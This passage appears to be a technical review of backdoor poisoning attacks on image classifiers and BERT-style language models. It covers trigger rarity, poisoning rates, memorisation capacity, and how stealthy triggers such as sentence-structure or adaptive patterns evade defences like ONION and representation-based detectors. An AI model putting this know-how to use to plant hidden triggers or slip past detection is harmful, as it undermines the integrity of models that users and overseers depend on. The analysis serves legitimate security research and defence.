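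Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a trigger's direction on artificial data with two measurements. The two classes were 6 units apart along the first measurement, and the variances were 3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. They trained a smoothing method on 100 examples, 20% of them poisoned, with triggers of length 1, 3 or 5 at five different angles. Longer triggers worked better, and errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the trigger pointed along the second measurement.

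The sizes of the shifts fit the density rule, which requires a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations at 20% poisoning. Along the second measurement, a trigger of length 1 produces a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, and a trigger of length 3 produces a shift of 4.2.

But the direction of least variance in this experiment was also perpendicular to the line joining the two classes. A trigger along that line moves inputs towards or away from the target class, which affects the errors regardless of how rare the inputs become. Testing rarity alone would require triggers along at least two directions perpendicular to the line, with different variances.

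### Room for an extra rule

A backdoor can exploit a direction that clean data leave unused only if the model is able to use that direction. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity to measure this ability. It is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still labelling clean inputs correctly with probability 1. An input is irrelevant if clean data essentially never produce it.

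Suppose each input has two measurements, and the second is always 0 in clean data. The first lies between 1 and 2 for positive examples and between −2 and −1 for negative ones. The linear rule "positive if x₁ > 0" classifies them all correctly, and so does

positive if x₁ − 3x₂ > 0

because x₂ is 0. If the trigger sets x₂ to 1, the new rule turns every positive example negative, since x₁ − 3 is below zero for every x₁ up to 2. The weight on x₂ was free, and the backdoor uses it. In general, if inputs have d measurements but clean data occupy only s dimensions and leave a gap around the decision boundary, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least d − s.

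Now suppose clean data fill the whole plane around the origin, and the classifier must still be a straight line through the origin. Any tilt of the line puts some clean inputs on the wrong side, so the memorisation capacity is zero. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor, as they define it, exists if the capacity for the allowed triggers is at least 1, but not if it is 0.

Their definition of memorisation capacity requires the model to fit all the training data, clean and poisoned, without error. A Gaussian cloud extends over the whole plane, so a linear classifier has no capacity there under this definition. Yet the ideal learner could learn a trigger of 5 standard deviations almost perfectly while misclassifying fewer than one extra clean input in a thousand. The definition does not distinguish between a region that clean data reach once in a billion times and one they reach constantly. Memorisation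 capacity therefore shows whether a model has room for a backdoor, but does not rank triggers by rarity.

In the same example, a fainter trigger forces the boundary closer to the clean inputs. If the trigger sets x₂ to 0.1 instead of 1, the rule x₁ − 3x₂ no longer works. The rule x₁ − 30x₂ does, and clean accuracy is still perfect, but the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean input falls to 0.03, compared with 0.32 for x₁ − 3x₂ and 1 for the original rule. Manoj and Blum prove that a linear learner that must keep a minimum distance between the boundary and the data cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned data if the trigger is smaller than that distance and there are enough examples. This agrees with Cinà and colleagues, who found that strong regularisation kept simple models from learning weak triggers.

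Memorisation capacity also affects how many poisoned samples an attack needs. In Manoj and Blum's analysis, that number depends on the model's complexity and on how reliable the attacker wants the trigger to be, but not on the number of clean examples. If clean examples never fall where the triggered inputs are, adding more of them won't contradict the poisoned samples. In a region with some clean data, adding clean examples makes contradiction more likely, so the poisoning rate matters as well as the number of poisoned samples.

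Manoj and Blum show that if a linear model's inputs have far more dimensions than the clean data use, a random shift lies almost entirely in the unused directions and works as a trigger. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which directions are unused. If photographs or node features are like this, most arbitrary triggers are outliers, and making one that blends in takes deliberate effort.

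### Repetition as a substitute for rarity

The density rule compares p(x) with q(x), so a trigger can satisfy it in two ways. It can lower p(x) by moving inputs to where clean data are rare, or raise q(x) by making triggered inputs so similar that they concentrate in a small region.

Manoj and Blum give an example in which clean values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no gaps, and the model may switch labels a limited number of times along that range. With two more switches than the task needs, the model can give a different label to a single exact value in the middle of the clean range, such as 0.5. A clean input takes exactly that value with probability zero, so clean accuracy is unaffected.

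A less extreme version shows how much repetition is necessary. Suppose a trigger overwrites three independent Gaussian measurements with their average clean values, plus random variation a tenth as large as the natural spread. None of the three measurements is unusual on its own. The density ratio at the centre is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 80% of triggered inputs fall where the ratio is above 99, and the ideal learner gives the target label to only about 0.3% of clean inputs.

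A trigger can therefore be in-distribution according to any detector that looks for extreme values, and still be easy for an ideal learner to recognise. Wang and colleagues' model does not cover this case because it only allows triggers that add a constant shift, which leaves the triggered inputs as spread out as the clean ones. An image patch overwrites pixels, so it can both shift the inputs and change how spread out they are.

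This gives a statistical reason why DPGBA's nearly identical triggers on Cora could work without extreme values.

An ideal learner should also learn SBA's repeated trigger easily, since clean nodes are very unlikely to have the same trigger attached. SBA's low ASR on PubMed is more likely because the trigger only weakly affects the node's representation, or because the network has too few examples to learn from, than because clean data contradict the trigger.

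### How trigger strength trades against poison

An ideal learner can draw a boundary of any shape, but a real model has a limited choice. The single neuron studied by Seddik and Seddik shows what such a limit costs. Its trigger has a strength α and points in a fixed direction v, so the shift is η = α · v. They define

T = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

so that A = α · T is the same length in standard deviations as before. The trigger is independent of the difference between the classes, and π is the poisoned share of one class, which is about twice the share of the whole dataset.

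The required strength follows the power laws given earlier, π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier and π^(−1/4) for a neuron with a learned feature. To find the actual values, one starts from the separation S between the classes and the desired attack success rate a, and computes

κ = S · (S + Φ⁻¹(a)) / (1 + 2S²)

where Φ⁻¹(a) is the number of standard deviations below which a share a of a Gaussian lies. When π is small, the required strengths are

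- without feature learning: α = (1/T) · (2κ / ((1 − κ)π))^(1/2)
- with feature learning: α = (1/T) · (4κ / ((1 − κ)π))^(1/4)

Take S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, and an ASR of 90%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, κ = 1.5 × 2.78 / 5.5 = 0.76, and κ/(1 − κ) = 3.14. With π = 1%, the linear classifier needs

α = √(6.28 / 0.01) / T ≈ 25/T

and the neuron with a learned feature needs

α = (12.57 / 0.01)^(1/4) / T ≈ 6/T

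The formulas are exact only as the poisoned share of the training data approaches zero. With 1% of the data poisoned, solving Seddik and Seddik's full equations gives about 7.7/T with feature learning and still 25/T without it.

Under the rule for a single cloud, the same attack on an ideal learner requires a shift of about 4.6 standard deviations. The learners differ much more when poison is rarer.

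| Learner | Shift for 90% ASR, π = 1% | Shift for 90% ASR, π = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Neuron with a learned feature (small-poison formula) | 6.0 | 19 |
| Linear classifier (small-poison formula) | 25 | 250 |

Cutting the amount of poison a hundredfold raises the shift the ideal learner needs by only a quarter. Gaussian density falls so steeply in the tail that a slightly larger shift puts the trigger where clean examples are much rarer. The linear classifier and the neuron cannot respond only in the tail. Any weight they put on the trigger's direction also affects ordinary inputs, so training on clean examples keeps that weight small. All three learners need an outlier trigger at low poisoning rates, and the two simpler ones need a more extreme outlier.

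Seddik and Seddik suggest that the flatter law for feature learning could partly explain why backdooring language models of very different sizes takes nearly the same number of poisoned documents.

They also calculate how closely the feature must match the trigger. The overlap between them is 1 when they are perfectly aligned and 0 when they are unrelated. The π^(−1/4) law begins to apply once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4), which is 0.32 at 1% poison and 0.1 at 0.01%. A feature fixed at random has an overlap of about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.02 for 3,072 independent pixels. Learning a feature therefore matters a great deal, even if it matches the trigger only roughly.

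Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network with its features either nearly frozen or free to adapt, using artificial Gaussian data and pairs of classes from three image datasets. At every poison share they tried, the network with adaptable features needed a smaller trigger to reach attack success rates of 60% and 90%.

### Are high-variance directions cheaper?

A short calculation shows that Seddik and Seddik's definition of T conflicts with their remark that triggers take less effort along high-variance directions.

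Take the earlier example, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in two independent directions. The variances are 4 and 0.25, so

- in the high-variance direction, T = √(1/4) = 0.5 and α = 6/0.5 = 12
- in the low-variance direction, T = √(1/0.25) = 2 and α = 6/2 = 3

The trigger must be four times longer in the high-variance direction. In both directions it moves inputs by six standard deviations, since 12/2 and 3/0.5 are both 6. The linear classifier has the same ratio, with lengths of 50 and 12.5. The error is in the wording and does not affect the formulas, which agree with Wang and colleagues that a shorter trigger is enough in low-variance directions. Wang and colleagues make a similar slip in their proof, where they propose to minimise ηᵀ Σ⁻¹ η but then correctly name the direction that maximises it.

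Seddik and Seddik's experiments could not have exposed the error. To imitate a stealthy attacker, they always placed the trigger in the direction of greatest variance. A change in that direction may well be harder to notice than one of equal length elsewhere, because clean data already vary that way. But by their formula, it is also the direction that requires the longest trigger to reach a given ASR.

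### From these models to deep networks

The calculations assume a fixed input space, but a deep network learns its own representation during training. Wang and colleagues allow x to be a network's internal representation instead of the raw image, but they do not model how training changes it. A trigger that is rare as an image may be common in the representation if the network discards the detail that makes it rare. Density also does not account for simplicity bias, which could favour a common but simple trigger over a rare but complicated one.

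The evidence from deep networks that low-variance directions make attacks more effective is weak. Wang and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that WaNet and two adaptive attacks changed low-variance dimensions relatively more than a BadNets patch did. They present this as confirmation that those attacks are more effective, but the comparison shows only where the attacks move the data. Experiments by Abad and colleagues on the CIFAR datasets ranked the attacks differently, with networks learning WaNet's trigger least well.

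Many triggers, including those of GTA and ISSBA, also vary from one input to the next. Wang and colleagues cite ISSBA as an example that their result on unused directions explains, but their proof requires the same shift for every input. Varying shifts spread the triggered inputs over a larger region and lower their density at each point. Whether that matters depends on how many clean inputs share the region, so the result may still hold, but it needs a separate proof. The models also assume that the attacker relabels the poisoned samples, so they don't cover clean-label attacks.

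None of the models describes how training progresses. Wang and colleagues assume that a learner's error shrinks as fast on the poisoned data as it would on clean data, which rules out a trigger that is unusually slow to learn. Manoj and Blum assume that the learner has reached zero training error, and Seddik and Seddik solve for the best possible weights on unlimited data. The theory can therefore predict how far from the clean data a trigger must lie to work once training is finished, but not whether a network memorises an outlier trigger in fewer training steps than one that blends in.

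## Are invisible triggers in images harder to learn?

In theory, a trigger can be too faint to see and still move an image into a region where clean data are rare, so invisibility alone should not make it hard to learn. In experiments, however, networks often need more poisoned images to learn an invisible trigger than a visible patch. The reason is unclear because the triggers researchers compare differ in more than visibility.

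### Patches and invisible triggers at low poisoning rates

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks to find out which properties of a trigger matter. They used four standard image architectures and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). They varied the size, position and colour of a square patch, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training data.

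They also tested two invisible triggers: WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and SSBA (called ISSBA earlier), which uses a different trigger for each image. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the highest ASR was 99% for a patch, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. If the test images include the target class, as the study's definition of ASR suggests, a network that ignores the trigger would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. A score of 12% may therefore mean that the network learned almost nothing about the trigger.

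The difficulty is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Abad and colleagues started with pre-trained networks and froze most of the layers, so a faint distortion could disappear before it reached the layers that could still learn. They conclude that backdoors are easier to implant when a network trains from scratch. WaNet's training procedure also includes two images with other distortions and correct labels for every image with the trigger, so the network must learn to tell one warp from others. That would be hard even if the warps were visible.

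In a newer comparison, published in October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues trained the networks from scratch for 200 epochs. The table gives the ASR of a ResNet-18 at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.8% | 100% / 94.0% | 100% / 86.7% |
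| Blend (blended pattern) | 99.8% / 94.8% | 99.7% / 88.6% | 99.4% / 84.2% | 98.9% / 73.5% |
| DFST (style filter) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.9% | 100% / 99.8% | 99.5% / 99.7% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 98.5% / 95.3%* | 99.8% / 91.7% | 99.9% / 87.9% | 97.2% / 61.0% |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 99.8% / 69.5%* | 99.9% / 88.0% | 98.4% / 4.7% | 73.6% / 1.0% |

*At 2% instead of 0.3%.

At a 5% poisoning rate, the networks learned the invisible triggers almost as well as the visible ones, except for BppAttack on Imagenette. At the lower rate, they learned the invisible triggers less well than the visible ones. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues raised the lower rate to 2% for WaNet and BppAttack because networks have trouble learning such triggers from little poison. BppAttack still reached only 69.5%, with more than six times as much poison as the patch.

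Visibility does not explain the whole pattern. At 0.3%, WaNet did better than the blended pattern on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The attacks also differ in access, since WaNet, BppAttack and DFST let the attacker control training, whereas BadNets and Blend only alter the data. Attackers who control training insert triggered images batch by batch, which may show the network the trigger on more images than a fixed poisoned set would. This should have helped WaNet and BppAttack, so the difference in access is unlikely to explain their weaker results.

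WaNet's results also varied from run to run. Tajalli and colleagues trained four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds each, at 5% poisoning. The ASR varied by less than half a percentage point for BadNets, Blend and BppAttack, but ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for WaNet. A single run could therefore make WaNet's trigger look either easy or hard to learn.

The type of network mattered even more. On a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the ASR at 5% was 100% for BadNets and 99% for Blend, but 22% for WaNet and 3.5% for BppAttack. But the transformer reached 100% with Grond, a clean-label attack whose trigger changes CIFAR-10 images by about the same total amount as WaNet's. Grond's trigger is optimised, so a faint trigger can be effective if its pattern suits the network. As with the graph attacks, some of Grond's success may come from features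 the network would have responded to anyway.

### Learning speed and forgetting

Networks do not always learn visible triggers faster than less visible ones. In some BadNets runs, poisoned loss fell more slowly than clean loss. Wu and colleagues suspect that the patch was too small to survive data augmentation (random changes to training images that help the network generalise), so the network saw an incomplete trigger in some epochs. Networks mostly learned Blend's trigger and SIG's wave pattern, which both cover the whole image, faster than the clean data.

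Wu and colleagues also measured forgetting in networks trained with Blend. They counted an example as forgotten when the network predicted its training label in one epoch but not in the next. Networks forgot poisoned examples less often as the poisoning rate or the blend ratio increased. When both were high enough, networks forgot poisoned examples less often than clean ones. A faint trigger that appears in few training examples is therefore forgotten more often, as well as learned more slowly.

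Only the strength of the pattern changes here, so this comparison is cleaner than one between WaNet and a patch. Other attacks in *BackdoorBench* behaved similarly. BppAttack had a higher ASR when it left fewer colour levels and so altered the image more. The ASR of a clean-label patch dropped sharply when its strength fell below a fifth of the maximum. However, a stronger trigger is also a rarer one, as in the experiments by Cinà and colleagues.

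A network that has learned a faint pattern often responds to stronger versions of it too. Wu and colleagues trained networks with Blend at one blend ratio and tested them at others. Stronger patterns usually activated a backdoor learned from a weaker one, as Chen and colleagues had found with blended cartoons, but weaker patterns activated a backdoor learned from a stronger one less often.

### Quiet in the image, loud in the network

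Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces of ten attacks in the image, the network's representation and its parameters. They call a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour a footprint. For each dataset, they ranked the attacks on several measures and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1 (largest). Their averages for seven of the attacks are below.

| Attack | Image | Representation | Parameters |
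|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

BppAttack is the clearest example of a trigger that changes an image only slightly but has a large effect inside the network. On CIFAR-10, it changes a pixel by at most about 2% of its range, and its total change to the image is about a ninth of Blend's. Inside the network, its effect is larger than Blend's.

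One of the parameter measures scores each channel, a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. It divides the channel's response to the trigger in the backdoored network by its response in a clean network, then multiplies the result by an upper limit on how much the channel can amplify changes. On CIFAR-10, the average over channels was 21.0 for BppAttack, 16.2 for BadNets, 9.3 for WaNet and 3.7 for Blend.

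This reversal arises partly because the measure divides by a clean network's response, which is very small for a faint trigger. However, the undivided response also tended to be larger for the faint triggers (8.5 for BppAttack and 10.7 for WaNet) than for BadNets (3.9) and Blend (3.1). This makes sense if a network has to amplify a faint pattern before it can affect the network's answer. Learning to amplify it may take more poisoned examples, which would explain why invisible triggers do badly at low poisoning rates even if they are outliers.

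Across all the attacks, being harder to detect in the image did not predict being harder to detect in the model's parameters or representations. The average rank correlation between image and parameter measures was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.07. The interval for image and representation measures also includes zero. With only ten attacks, there is stronger evidence that these kinds of stealth differ than that improving one worsens another.

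The relation between footprint size and attack success depends on where the footprint is measured. Some attacks with very small footprints in the image, including BppAttack at 5%, had an ASR close to 100%, but the smallest footprints in the representation and parameters came with a lower ASR. For example, Adap-Patch on Tiny ImageNet had the smallest footprint in the representation and an ASR of 41.6%. However, a failed attack also leaves little trace, so this pattern does not show that such triggers are hard to learn.

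### Orthogonality and linearity

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues asked why the backdoor survives while the network learns its ordinary task. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 learned the backdoors from BadNets, Blend and WaNet within about ten epochs, while its clean accuracy kept improving for much longer. So an invisible trigger was not slow to learn in that experiment. The study assumes the attacker has full control of training.

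They therefore treat training as two stages, with the backdoor first and the clean task second. Let θ_b be the network's parameters after the first stage and θ_c its parameters after the second. For a triggered input x, the output after the second stage is approximately

f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

The gradient ∇f gives the direction in parameter space that changes the output on x fastest. If clean training moves the parameters at right angles to it, the last term is zero and the network still gives the target label. Orthogonality measures how close that angle is to 90 degrees, and Zhang and colleagues count about 70 degrees or more as orthogonal.

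For BadNets, the angle was 72 degrees after 10 epochs and 79 degrees after 100. The ASR of a network trained on the poisoned data for 10 epochs remained at 100% after 100 more epochs on clean data alone.

At an angle of 72 degrees, the backdoor and the clean task interfere little, but they are not independent. Directions 72 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.3, whereas two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. The equation is also an approximation that works best when parameters change only slightly, and a hundred epochs of training can change them a lot.

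Linearity means that a single flat boundary inside the network separates triggered inputs from clean ones. Many networks use units whose output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. A strong trigger pushes the units that respond to it well above the threshold, where they behave linearly. BadNets had a linearity score of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

Composite triggers, which combine normal features in one picture, scored low on both properties. So did label-specific triggers, which change the answer only for images from one class. In both cases, the network must use features from its ordinary task to recognise when the backdoor should apply. Clean training is then more likely to disturb the backdoor, because the two tasks share parts of the network.

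This suggests how blending in could make triggers harder to memorise. The network might learn a trigger made of normal features and then partly overwrite it, while an outlier trigger is stored in parts of the network that nothing else uses. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the error for triggered inputs that is looser when the gradients for clean and triggered inputs overlap more. But a looser bound does not mean that the error rises, and they use low orthogonality and linearity mainly to explain why defences fail against successful attacks. They also treat both properties as adjustable without making the attack fail.

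Abad and colleagues found something closer to overwriting. In their frozen networks, brief further training sharply reduced the ASR of WaNet and SSBA, even when they removed no neurons. These triggers, which had been harder to learn, were also easier to forget. Tajalli and colleagues did not repeat the test on networks trained from scratch, where the backdoor may be more firmly established.

### Triggers that do not separate in the representation

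Qi and others (2023) designed two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, to avoid forming a separate cluster in the network's representation. According to Tajalli and colleagues, the attacks do this by weakening the association between the trigger and the target class. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at 5% and 0.3% poisoning.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
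|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% / 92.2% | 66.7% / 3.0% | 41.6% / 0.3% | 20.2% / 0.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% / 87.9% | 90.6% / 82.0% | 96.4% / 81.6% | 94.9% / 54.4% |

At 0.3%, Adap-Blend scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower than ordinary Blend on the first three datasets and 19 points lower on Imagenette. The two attacks change test images by almost the same amount, so the strength of the trigger at test time cannot explain the difference. But the adaptive pattern is about half as strong during training, so the network had a fainter pattern to learn from and a weaker link between that pattern and the label.

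Adap-Patch lost far more, except on CIFAR-10 at 0.3%, where raising the poisoning rate to 5% reduced its ASR from 92% to 30%. The trigger is just as rare at either rate, so blending in cannot explain the drop. Something about how the attack uses additional examples must make the trigger less useful to the network.

A trigger can blend into the representation and still be memorised. Tajalli and colleagues trained Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poisoning rate fifteen times, with different seeds and target classes, and the lowest attack success rate was 71.5%. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The score was between 0.02 and 0.20 in these runs, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary patch at the same poisoning rate.

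Narcissus had an even lower score, −0.01, with an ASR of 98.9%. But the score is calculated from poisoned training images, which in a clean-label attack belong to the target class, so they can be expected to mix with that class. Their triggers are also only about a third as strong as those in the test images. On another measure, which uses triggered test images, these images differed clearly from clean ones for both Narcissus and Adap-Patch.

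In *Confidence-Driven Sampling for Backdoor Attacks*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) kept the trigger the same and changed which images received it. They chose images that a clean network could not confidently assign to either their own class or the target class. After poisoning and relabelling, these images lay closer to the target class and were harder to detect as outliers.

He and colleagues analysed the cost in a simple model with two round classes of radius r and a classifier that separates them with a straight line. The attacker relabels one example and shifts it by a trigger of strength ε in the direction t. When ε is small, the ASR rises with

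ε · cos(t, x̃ − μ) − ‖x̃ − μ‖/2 − r/2

where x̃ is the poisoned example, μ is the centre of its original class, and the cosine compares the trigger's direction with the direction from μ to x̃. If the cosine stays the same, moving the example one unit further from its original class lowers the expression by half a unit. An example near the boundary is therefore less of an outlier in its new class, but also teaches the classifier less about the trigger.

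This result appears to contradict the clean-label experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, in which hard examples made the attack much more successful. Competition between features can explain both results. In a clean-label attack, hard images are the ones whose content disagrees most with their labels. When the attacker changes the labels, the images that disagree most are those typical of their original class.

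The advantage of typical images is small in practice. He and colleagues found that choosing images near the boundary reduced the attack success rate only slightly when there was no defence. Wu and colleagues tried a similar selection with four attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, and it generally did about as well as choosing at random. Two other ways of choosing uncertain images did worse, and at 10% most of the methods gave similar results. These results don't suggest that triggers are much harder to learn when they blend into the representation, although weakening their link to the label does make them harder to learn.

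### Ordinary objects as triggers

An object that belongs in photographs tests blending in more directly than a faint distortion does, because it can be large and visible without being an outlier. For example, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto images of cats, and a network learned to associate the hats with the target class. To find out whether hats are harder to learn, one would need to compare them with unnatural objects of the same size and contrast, pasted onto the same images.

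When Chen and colleagues used glasses as triggers in photographs of faces, purple sunglasses worked far better than black-framed glasses. Both are ordinary objects in such photographs, so being ordinary does not determine whether a network learns a trigger. The purple pair may have been rarer as well as larger, so either rarity or size could explain the difference.

Composite triggers are harder to classify as in-distribution or outlier. Suppose the trigger is a bicycle and an umbrella in the same picture. Each object is common alone, but the two may rarely appear together. An ideal learner would compare how often the pair occurs in clean and poisoned pictures, so the trigger could be an outlier for this learner even though a detector that checks one object at a time would not flag it.

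The network must also learn that neither object alone is the trigger, because clean pictures of bicycles and umbrellas keep their own labels. That rule is more complicated than detecting a red square. If a composite trigger needed more poisoned data than a patch, the cause could be the more complicated rule rather than how normal the trigger's parts look.

### Changing the colour but not the size

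The patch experiments by Abad and colleagues come closest to varying rarity alone. On MNIST, white patches in the corners worked but black ones did poorly. The corners are already black, so a black patch there changes almost nothing. At the limit of blending in, the clean and triggered images are identical but have different labels, so the network has no trigger to learn.

A white patch in the middle of the image, where the digit is, did not work until it was 8% of the image's width and height. White pixels are common there and rare in the corners, so this fits the claim that outliers are easier to learn. But the patch also covers part of the digit and changes little where the digit is already white, so, like the black patch in the corner, it is a weaker trigger as well as a more common one.

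The results on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain by strength. When patches smaller than 8% were in the middle of the photograph, black and white ones had a low ASR on every network except AlexNet, while a green one worked. The green (RGB 102, 179, 92) is less than a third as far from mid-grey as black or white is, so it should usually change the photograph less. Small dark and bright areas, such as eyes, wheels or windows, are common in the middle of photographs, but a plain square of this green is probably rare.

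Rarity is a plausible reason, but Abad and colleagues did not measure how common each patch was in clean images. They tested only one shade of green, and a pre-trained network may already have features that respond to it. An 8% patch also worked in black or white, so a larger size could make up for a common colour. In general, size affected the ASR more than the poisoning rate did. With 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, for example, increasing a black corner patch from 6% to 8% raised a ResNet's ASR from 40% to over 90%.

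Position had the opposite effect on Tiny ImageNet. Patches in the corners usually had an ASR close to zero, while patches in the middle worked in every colour, with green working best. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects are less often centred in these photographs than in the other datasets. The best position for a trigger depends on which parts of the image the network relies on, as well as on what clean images contain at that position.

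Unlike the comparisons between different attacks, the colour comparison holds size, position, poisoning rate and network constant. WaNet and BppAttack are both less visible and weaker signals than a patch, the adaptive attacks also make the trigger less consistent with the label, and Grond and Narcissus use optimised patterns. The green patch is therefore the best evidence from these image experiments that a rarer trigger is easier to learn at the same size, but the result comes from one colour and mostly frozen networks.

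## Do rare words make stronger triggers than ordinary phrasing in language models?

An attacker who poisons text can insert an outlier trigger, such as the meaningless string "cf", or create an in-distribution trigger by rewriting a sentence in ordinary words so that only its grammar or style marks it. Rarity is easier to measure in text than in images, because one can count how often a word or sentence pattern occurs in the training data.

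### From odd words to sentence structure

In 2020, Kurita and others inserted rare, meaningless tokens into training sentences for BERT, then a standard language model for classifying text. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model handles as one unit.) Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *Hidden Killer* that the backdoor largely survived further training on clean data. A rare token helps an attacker for the same reason as the dark corner pixel in *BadNets*. The model keeps a separate list of numbers for each token, so if a token such as "cf" never appears in clean sentences, the model learns its meaning only from the poisoned samples.

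Qi and colleagues used sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing program rewrote the poisoned sentences so that each began with a subordinate clause. For example, "The film bored me" might become "When I saw the film, it bored me." They compared this trigger with a handful of rare words and with a fixed sentence inserted at a random point. They poisoned 20% of the training data.

On BERT, the rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers both had an attack success rate of 100% on film reviews, offensive posts and news articles. The sentence-structure trigger reached 98.2%, 99.2% and 99.9% respectively. On an LSTM, an older and weaker type of network, sentence structure did slightly better than rare words on two of the three datasets. But almost any trigger succeeds when a fifth of the data is poisoned, so these results are weak evidence about which one is easier to learn.

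Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on BERT in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, apparently at a poisoning rate of 10%. They added a trigger that rewrites text in the style of the Bible, and they also tested each trigger on a model trained without the poisoned samples. The table gives the ASR on the poisoned model, then on the clean one.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Hateful and offensive posts | News articles |
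|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% / 10.6% | 100% / 7.1% | 100% / 1.1% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% / 12.5% | 100% / 6.9% | 100% / 0.9% |
| Sentence structure | 89.8% / 29.9% | 97.1% / 7.9% | 98.1% / 5.1% |
| Bible style | 80.0% / 28.3% | 71.6% / 4.1% | 84.5% / 5.9% |

Syntactic triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) 2 to 10 points lower than the rare word, and style triggers were 16 to 28 points lower. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) also describes both types as less effective than single words. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) states that style triggers achieve an ASR above 90%, but they fell short of that on all three datasets here.

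The true gap on film reviews is wider than it looks, because part of the 89.8% did not come from the poisoning. A clean model already gave the target label to about 30% of the reviews rewritten with the structure trigger, perhaps because the rewriting blurred their sentiment.

The fixed sentence, "I watch this 3D movie", worked as well as the meaningless "tq", even though it contains no rare words and could appear in a film review. The same words appear in the same order in every poisoned sample and almost nowhere else, so the sentence as a whole became a distinctive pattern.

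### Ordinary to read, rare to count

Sentences with the structure trigger blend in very well by some measures. Qi and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. It averaged 187 for film reviews with the structure trigger, compared with 224 for normal reviews, 249 for those with the fixed sentence and 302 for those with a rare word. The researchers also asked people to pick out 40 poisoned sentences mixed with 160 normal ones. On a detection scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms, people scored 10 for the structure trigger, 73 for the rare word and 87 for the fixed sentence.

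A defence called ONION detects outlier words by deleting any word whose removal makes the sentence much less surprising. With BERT on film reviews, it lowered the attack success rate of the rare-word trigger from 100% to 40%, but lowered the structure trigger's rate only from 98.2% to 98.0%.

However, the structure itself made up only 0.01% of the film reviews, or about one sentence in the whole training set. Qi and colleagues picked the least frequent of the twenty sentence patterns that their paraphrasing program handled best. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) use the same pattern and also describe it as low-frequency. Such a trigger is in-distribution for a detector based on perplexity but an outlier for one that counts sentence patterns. Most comparisons of rare-word and syntactic triggers are therefore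 between two kinds of outlier.

Qi and colleagues did vary the rarity of the pattern in one experiment, using BERT and film reviews.

| Sentence pattern | Share of clean training sentences | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subject and verb phrase | 32.16% | 88.9% | 86.6% |
| Noun phrase alone | 17.20% | 94.2% | 89.7% |
| Two clauses joined by a conjunction | 5.60% | 95.0% | 90.2% |
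| Subordinate clause alone | 1.40% | 95.4% | 89.2% |
| Question | 0.02% | 95.8% | 89.8% |
| Subordinate clause, then main clause | 0.01% | 96.9% | 90.4% |

The attack success rate rises at every step as the pattern becomes rarer, as the outlier claim predicts. The attack method is the same throughout, so this is a better test than most comparisons on graphs and images. But two-thirds of the increase comes in the step from the most common pattern to the second most common. Making the pattern a further 1,700 times rarer adds less than three percentage points.

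The 88.9% for plain sentences is surprisingly high, since a third of the clean reviews have that pattern. If BERT had responded to the pattern alone, it would have labelled about 89% of the clean negative reviews with that pattern as positive. This would have lowered clean accuracy by roughly 14 points if half of the reviews with that pattern are negative. Clean accuracy was actually about four points lower than with the rarest pattern.

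BERT must therefore have distinguished many of the rewritten sentences from natural ones with the same pattern, perhaps by recognising the paraphrasing program's typical wording. If so, it learned a rarer trigger than the researchers intended, and even the plain-sentence result does not show that it can learn a truly common pattern.

### Memorising a repeated element

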